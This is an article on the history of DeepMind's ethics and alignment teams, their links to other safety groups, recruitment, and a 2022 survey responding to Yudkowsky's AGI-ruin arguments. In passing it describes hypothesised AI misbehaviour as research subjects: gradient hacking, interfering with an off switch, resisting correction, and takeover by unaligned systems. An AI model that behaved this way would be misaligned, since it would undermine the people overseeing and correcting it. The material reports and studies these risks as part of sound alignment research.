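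There is also a good case for specialization. Few people can both prove a theorem about Q-learning and judge whether a hospital has handled patient records lawfully. A single team would probably have put urgent complaints about current products ahead of research that might not matter for ten years. Having separate groups protected that research. Irving's team could also use present harms to test its methods, as when it searched a language model for offensive answers.

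The published evidence suggests that specialization worked fairly well for research once the two groups had a common subject, but the collaboration came late. Gabriel's acknowledgments show contact by 2020, and the known joint papers date from 2021, more than three years after the unit launched. There is no public evidence that the two groups together changed a product decision.

### What became of the unit

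The organization is less clear after the launch. DeepMind described the safety team and Ethics & Society as separate groups in its 2017 review. In December 2019, when the Future of Life Institute asked Leike about DeepMind's approaches to safety, he listed his own team's three subteams and added "also an ethics research team, and then there's a policy team". He did not mention Ethics & Society by name. DeepMind may have divided the unit in two by then, or Leike may have been describing its parts informally.

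The name was probably still in use around that time. DeepMind's podcast episode page *AI for everyone* calls Harding the unit's co-lead and links to an exhibition that was open until October 2020. An undated DeepMind job advertisement, *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, was for a role working with the company's life sciences teams on the consequences of their research. By then, the ethics staff were examining DeepMind's own projects, which was closer to what Suleyman had wanted than to the arrangement reported at the launch.

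DeepMind later hired a Strategy and Governance team, which Allan Dafoe led by March 2023. It studied, among other things, the rules and institutions that very capable AI would need, which overlapped with the unit's theme of governance and accountability. Irving welcomed the team's growth and wanted safety research to have equally close links with the Ethics Team. DeepMind therefore still had an ethics team while it was expanding its governance research.

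DeepMind does not seem to have announced the end of Ethics & Society, and it is unclear whether the company closed the unit, renamed it or merged it with other teams. Legassick was still at DeepMind when he co-wrote the 2021 paper on language models. Harding was not a co-author, and it is not known when either leader left the unit.

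## What ties did the team have to alignment researchers elsewhere?

The team belonged to a small network of researchers and nonprofits that already took the dangers of AGI seriously. Several members came from the network's institutes, and the team advertised jobs and published much of its thinking on the network's websites. But people in the network disagreed about a lot. In 2022, team members who answered a survey largely rejected one of the central arguments for expecting AGI to end in ruin. Others in the network thought nobody should do safety research at a company like DeepMind.

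### Shared people

Victoria Krakovna kept her connection with the Future of Life Institute after she joined DeepMind, and the institute's profile of her lists both positions. In it, she called DeepMind a great place to work on safety because watching AI become more capable informed her research. Jan Leike kept a formal tie to Oxford. In 2018, Wiblin and Harris introduced him as both a DeepMind scientist and a research associate at the university's Future of Humanity Institute.

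Rohin Shah came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded. Shah told 80,000 Hours in June 2023 that the center used to be basically the only place to do a doctorate on AI safety. Leike admired Russell as one of the few computer science professors who engaged with long-term questions about AI, and said he didn't know why more people weren't saying the same things.

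The field was small, so the same names appear at several institutions, but people with a shared background did not necessarily hold the same views. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Wiblin asked Shah for the strongest argument against the letter, and Shah gave one that applied particularly to safety research.

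Shah said it was plausible, though not certain, that a pause would leave researchers less time to study the models that come just before dangerous systems. Those models matter because some safety research works better with more capable models. A better model, for example, writes better criticisms of another model's answers. Suppose dangerous systems would arrive in 2030 without a pause. They could still arrive then with one if the date depends on computer hardware, more efficient algorithms and how much money people will spend, since all of these could continue to advance during the pause. Shah also said he would favor slowing AI progress worldwide if somebody could enforce it, and that many of his colleagues agreed, including some who did not work on existential risk.

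### Seminars and joint papers

The team's closest institutional tie in the early years was with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The institute announced that it and DeepMind were holding monthly seminars for their safety researchers, and that it had just hosted one for the first time. The undated announcement is probably from the second half of 2016, because it mentions a prize from a June 2016 conference and still describes Leike as the institute's own researcher. It is unclear how long the seminars continued.

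Leike and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau had won that best student paper prize for their work on the variant of AIXI that picks a possible world at random. Orseau's other Oxford collaborator, Stuart Armstrong, coauthored "Safely Interruptible Agents" with him. Armstrong told the Future of Humanity Institute that few people in machine learning were aware of such problems because AI safety was so new, and that he looked forward to working with others at DeepMind. A partner at a famous laboratory gave the institute, which was outside mainstream machine learning, a way to reach people in the field.

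The ties to MIRI, the Berkeley nonprofit, were looser. MIRI had an indirect link to the interruptibility paper through Armstrong, who was one of its research associates. Leike wrote a paper with MIRI researchers on idealized agents that learn to predict one another, but it came out of his doctorate, not the team's work.

The team's best-known joint research was with OpenAI, starting with the 2017 paper on human preferences that Leike wrote with researchers there. By 2019 several groups were also working on similar ideas without writing papers together. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that recursive reward modeling had much in common with projects at OpenAI and at Ought, a nonprofit research group. All of this work tried to build a training signal for tasks too hard for a person to judge directly.

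### Recruitment

The team also looked for staff in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. 80,000 Hours belongs to this movement, and its 2018 interview with Leike was largely a guide to getting a job like his. A user named vishal, probably Vishal Maini, also advertised governance jobs at DeepMind on the Effective Altruism Forum.

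In May 2022 Shah and Geoffrey Irving posted *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They said applicants did not need to have read hundreds of blog posts about alignment. But forum readers would find their sample interview question familiar. It was whether a helpful AI agent would "gradient hack", or deliberately influence how training changes it, if it learned about its own training. Shah and Irving said the question had no correct answer, that candidates could ask what the term meant, and that they wanted to see how people reasoned about something confusing.

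The comments show how the network supplied candidates, with one part paying people to retrain for jobs that another part was advertising. One reader was halfway through a six-month grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund linked to effective altruism, to move from general machine learning into safety. The reader asked whether to apply now or in three months. Shah made inquiries and suggested applying immediately but asking for a later interview, when the extra study would help.

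Shah selected for motives as well as skills. DeepMind required applicants to explain their interest in alignment so that he could screen out the uninterested before interviews. When it had asked only for a cover letter, he couldn't tell who was uninterested and who just hadn't mentioned their interest. The requirement probably made the team more committed. It also made the team less likely to hire somebody who doubted that AGI was dangerous, which matters when its members cite their agreement with one another as evidence.

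Applicants for research scientist jobs on the Alignment Team had to take a coding interview even if they wanted to do mostly conceptual work. Shah said he didn't trust abstract reasoning about AI from people with very little understanding of how the systems work in practice. The jobs also required living in London, and one commenter guessed that 90% of interested people elsewhere would not move. Shah agreed that DeepMind's ban on fully remote work lost the team a lot of potential talent, but he also saw benefits in working together and did not plan to seek an exception.

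### Writing for two audiences

The team wrote conference papers for machine learning researchers and forum posts for people already interested in alignment. Shah told 80,000 Hours that machine learning as a field was "fairly allergic to conceptual arguments", because theories about neural networks had often failed to predict the results of experiments. Alignment Forum readers were much more willing to follow a long argument about systems that did not exist yet.

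Leike thought safety researchers should do more to meet the first group's standards. In his 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said that people concerned with long-term safety had moved from almost philosophical arguments to abstract mathematics and then to experiments, but that some were still at the first stage. He said they wrote "a lot of vague blog posts" that others could neither criticize properly nor build on. He wanted technical claims specific enough for a reader to identify a wrong step.

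Leike also thought the habit of reasoning from first principles had a drawback. It can lead to new ideas because the thinker isn't bound by what others have tried, but somebody who ignores the existing literature may spend months rediscovering a known method, or one that has already failed. He advised safety researchers to learn the vocabulary of machine learning and write papers for NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. He still liked blog posts for spreading ideas, and his own team wrote them.

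Benchmarks, or standard tests, were another way to reach mainstream researchers. Leike's example was ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Anyone could download it, test a program and compare scores, so researchers competed to improve. A good safety benchmark could create the same competition, and a high score would help a researcher publish a paper or get a job. He admitted that testing for the dangers that concerned him most, such as an agent interfering with its off switch, required environments too complicated for the agents of 2019.

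Leike was careful about tone too. He told Wiblin and Harris that "AI safety" was an unfortunate name because it seemed to imply that other AI research was unsafe, "which is not true". He disliked the public division between people who cared only about current problems, such as unemployment, and people who were alarmed about the far future. His caution made sense with colleagues who might otherwise stop listening. A critic of DeepMind could also take it as a sign that an employee will hesitate to call his employer's research dangerous.

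The team's forum posts from 2022 partly answered Leike's complaint about vagueness. Krakovna said she and her colleagues had found the original description of the "sharp left turn" too unclear to evaluate, and had each understood it differently. They broke this threat model into three claims: that an AI's abilities would jump, that alignment methods would fail, and that people would be unable to step in. Readers could then accept one claim and reject another, which was hard to do with the original.

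These were arguments rather than experiments, and Shah put limited weight on such work even when he took part in it. He said in 2023 that most conceptual writing on the Alignment Forum wouldn't change his mind much, because there were probably counterarguments he hadn't thought of. He made a few exceptions, including the argument for goal misgeneralization, which many machine learning researchers would not accept without a demonstration.

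Shah was also doubtful about research into the foundations of intelligence, such as MIRI's. His best guess was that some of its supporters expected AI to change abruptly when a system discovered how to pursue goals relentlessly and gather power. If AI did change that way, researchers would learn little about what came after from methods tested before. Shah expected progress to be more continuous. He suspected that the supporters he was describing would not accept his account of the disagreement.

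### The 2022 survey on AGI ruin

The fullest comparison of the team's views with those of MIRI is *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, which Krakovna posted in August 2022. It responds to a list of 43 arguments that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI, had published that June, in which he argued that AGI would most likely kill everyone. Eight members of the Alignment Team rated each argument from "agree" to "disagree" and added anonymous comments.

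The respondents accepted much of Yudkowsky's account of the technical problem. They disagreed more with his view of what people could do about it.

| Yudkowsky's claim | Overall response | A respondent's comment |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not stop at human ability | Among the most accepted | The change need not be sudden |
| A sufficiently intelligent unaligned system could easily take over | Among the most accepted | Much depends on the words "sufficiently high" |
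| Training on a simple, exact goal does not produce a system that pursues it | Among the most accepted | Training should still push the system toward that goal |
| A system that plans for outcomes will naturally resist correction | Among the most accepted | Developers may be able to avoid building systems that care only about outcomes |
| Somebody must carry out a "pivotal act" to prevent disaster | Among the most rejected | People could end the danger without one |
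| Alignment researchers confuse two incompatible approaches | Among the most rejected | Few people actually do this |
| Nobody knows how to train people to notice deadly problems for themselves | Among the most rejected | No existing field requires everyone to invent all the arguments |
| A world that survives would already have a plan | Among the most rejected | Many such worlds may not have one |

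A pivotal act is an action that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. Yudkowsky argued that someone must use a powerful, aligned AI system to carry one out, because governments and companies can't all agree not to build AGI and a weak system can't stop those who go ahead. In his view, any system that powerful could also kill everyone, so its builders must align it correctly on their first serious attempt.

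Most of the respondents who commented agreed that somebody had to end the dangerous period, but disliked the idea that a small group had to do it with one dramatic action. An AGI could instead help people write better regulations, explain the risks or improve alignment research. One respondent thought Yudkowsky had the politics backward: a small group would want to build an extremely ambitious AGI, and most of the world would prefer more limited systems. Krakovna later added that deploying an AGI to stop everybody else's would itself be very risky.

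This alternative depends on cooperation, and whether the world could cooperate to avoid AGI was among the questions that divided the respondents most. One thought an agreement among Western laboratories was feasible and might provide enough time. Others called worldwide cooperation very difficult, and one who mostly disagreed with Yudkowsky did so "more on principle than via seeing a stable solution". The team therefore had good reasons to dislike the pivotal act, but it had not worked out a replacement.

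The respondents also differed over whether researchers could check a powerful system's work. Yudkowsky held that no plan simple enough for people to check could be powerful enough to save the world. One respondent disagreed, arguing that checking work is easier than producing it, an assumption that also supported Leike's reward modeling. Two thought interpretability might eventually let researchers verify a system's goals, while another agreed with Yudkowsky that the existing tools were inadequate.

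The ratings are less informative than they look because respondents often accepted a statement but not what it implied. For example, Yudkowsky wrote that discovering that a moderately capable system is planning to kill people doesn't enable anyone to build a stronger one that isn't. Several respondents mostly agreed, but one pointed out that such a discovery would completely change the public debate about AI. Krakovna and her colleagues concluded that they should have asked for two ratings, one for the statement and one for its effect on the risk.

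The eight people who answered were only part of the team. Some rated Yudkowsky's original text, while others used the team's short summaries of it. Krakovna sorted each row of answers from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't tell whether one person rejected most of the arguments or different people rejected different ones.

In a review over a year later, she thought the overall pattern probably still held, perhaps with somewhat more disagreement, but she had not repeated the survey. She had become more hopeful about global cooperation because many more people had acknowledged the risks. No other group had run the survey, though a few had asked for the template. The survey shows where these eight differed from Yudkowsky, but not how researchers at OpenAI or Berkeley would have answered.

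### A 10 to 50% chance of doom

The survey did not ask how likely a catastrophe was. The only figure for the team comes from the 2022 comment, apparently by Krakovna, that also gave the team's size. An overview of alignment groups had sorted them by how hard they thought alignment was, and the comment placed DeepMind's team in the "fairly hard" category, which covered a 10 to 50% probability of doom.

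This was one member's impression of her colleagues, and the overview set the limits of the category. She did not say how many colleagues she had asked or what period the probability covered. The range is also very wide, from 10% to 50%, and resembles Shane Legg's 2011 estimate for human extinction. The team might not have wanted a narrower range, since Shah thought nobody had very compelling arguments that AI would be either dangerous or safe by default.

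Even the bottom of the range, a 10% chance that AGI will end in disaster, raises the awkward question of why researchers who believe this would work for a company that is trying to build it.

### The objection to working at an AGI company

Some people in the network thought researchers shouldn't take safety jobs at any AGI company. The forum writer Remmelt argued this in early 2024 in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*. Remmelt claimed that the companies' leaders intend to keep building larger systems and rely on safety researchers to assure them that a general method of control can still be found. Remmelt also argued that presenting the companies as places that will improve safety draws in idealistic, talented people, and wanted the companies to admit openly that they were being reckless.

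In a comment on Remmelt's post, Derek Shiller asked whether it would really be better if nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind worked on safety, or if those companies had to hire less capable or less worried people. Remmelt preferred honesty about the danger to repairs he considered small. 80,000 Hours also disagreed with Remmelt. It said it listed jobs at these companies mainly because they could be the best career step for some of its readers, even outside safety.

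That reply supports part of the objection by confirming that the network also sent people to AGI companies for work other than safety research. Nobody seems to have counted how many took such jobs at DeepMind. The safety team was only about 2% of the company, so its members could not have added much to DeepMind's speed through their numbers alone.

OpenAI used one of their methods, reward modeling, to make ChatGPT. In June 2023 Shah told 80,000 Hours that making models behave well had become the bottleneck in getting useful products to the public. He said this partly to explain why colleagues had grown more interested in safety. It also means a safety team that does its job well can help its employer release products sooner.

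The evidence on respectability is weaker. Shah and Irving used the team's concern with existential risk to recruit researchers, but DeepMind said little about the team in public during its early years. Legg also believed the field had gained credibility from DeepMind, so both may have benefited.

The team answered the objection by arguing that people had to work inside a laboratory to influence it. Leike had made this argument in 2019, and Shah gave a more specific version in 2023. Shah expected experts to disagree about a collection of imperfect techniques, rather than anyone discovering a single one that guaranteed alignment. A laboratory could therefore easily choose a bad method when the right adviser would have recommended a cheaper and safer one. He expected most of his impact to come from giving that advice, probably to DeepMind.

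Access to models was another reason to work at DeepMind, but only for some research. Shah said the largest models were very helpful for work in which AI systems supervise each other. By his account, much useful safety research could be done elsewhere, such as studying the internal workings of smaller, freely available models or searching for failures in commercial ones.

It is harder to establish whether advice from inside the company changes decisions. A team member, apparently Krakovna, wrote in a forum comment that the team could not shut down projects but could make recommendations and contribute to decisions about them. Shah described a similar position to Wiblin in December 2025. If he thought a model was unsafe, he could tell his manager, Anca Dragan, who could recommend against releasing it, but Google's chief executive could overrule them. Shah did not consider a veto healthy and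 saw his job as giving decision makers the right information. He also thought well-informed outside auditors could do some of what insiders do, so he did not see working at the company as the only way to have influence.

He said Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their minds about safety. With perhaps one exception, he said, they named an improvement in AI capabilities, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The safety team's years of talks and workshops apparently persuaded fewer colleagues than GPT-4 did, although the team was there to advise them once they became interested.
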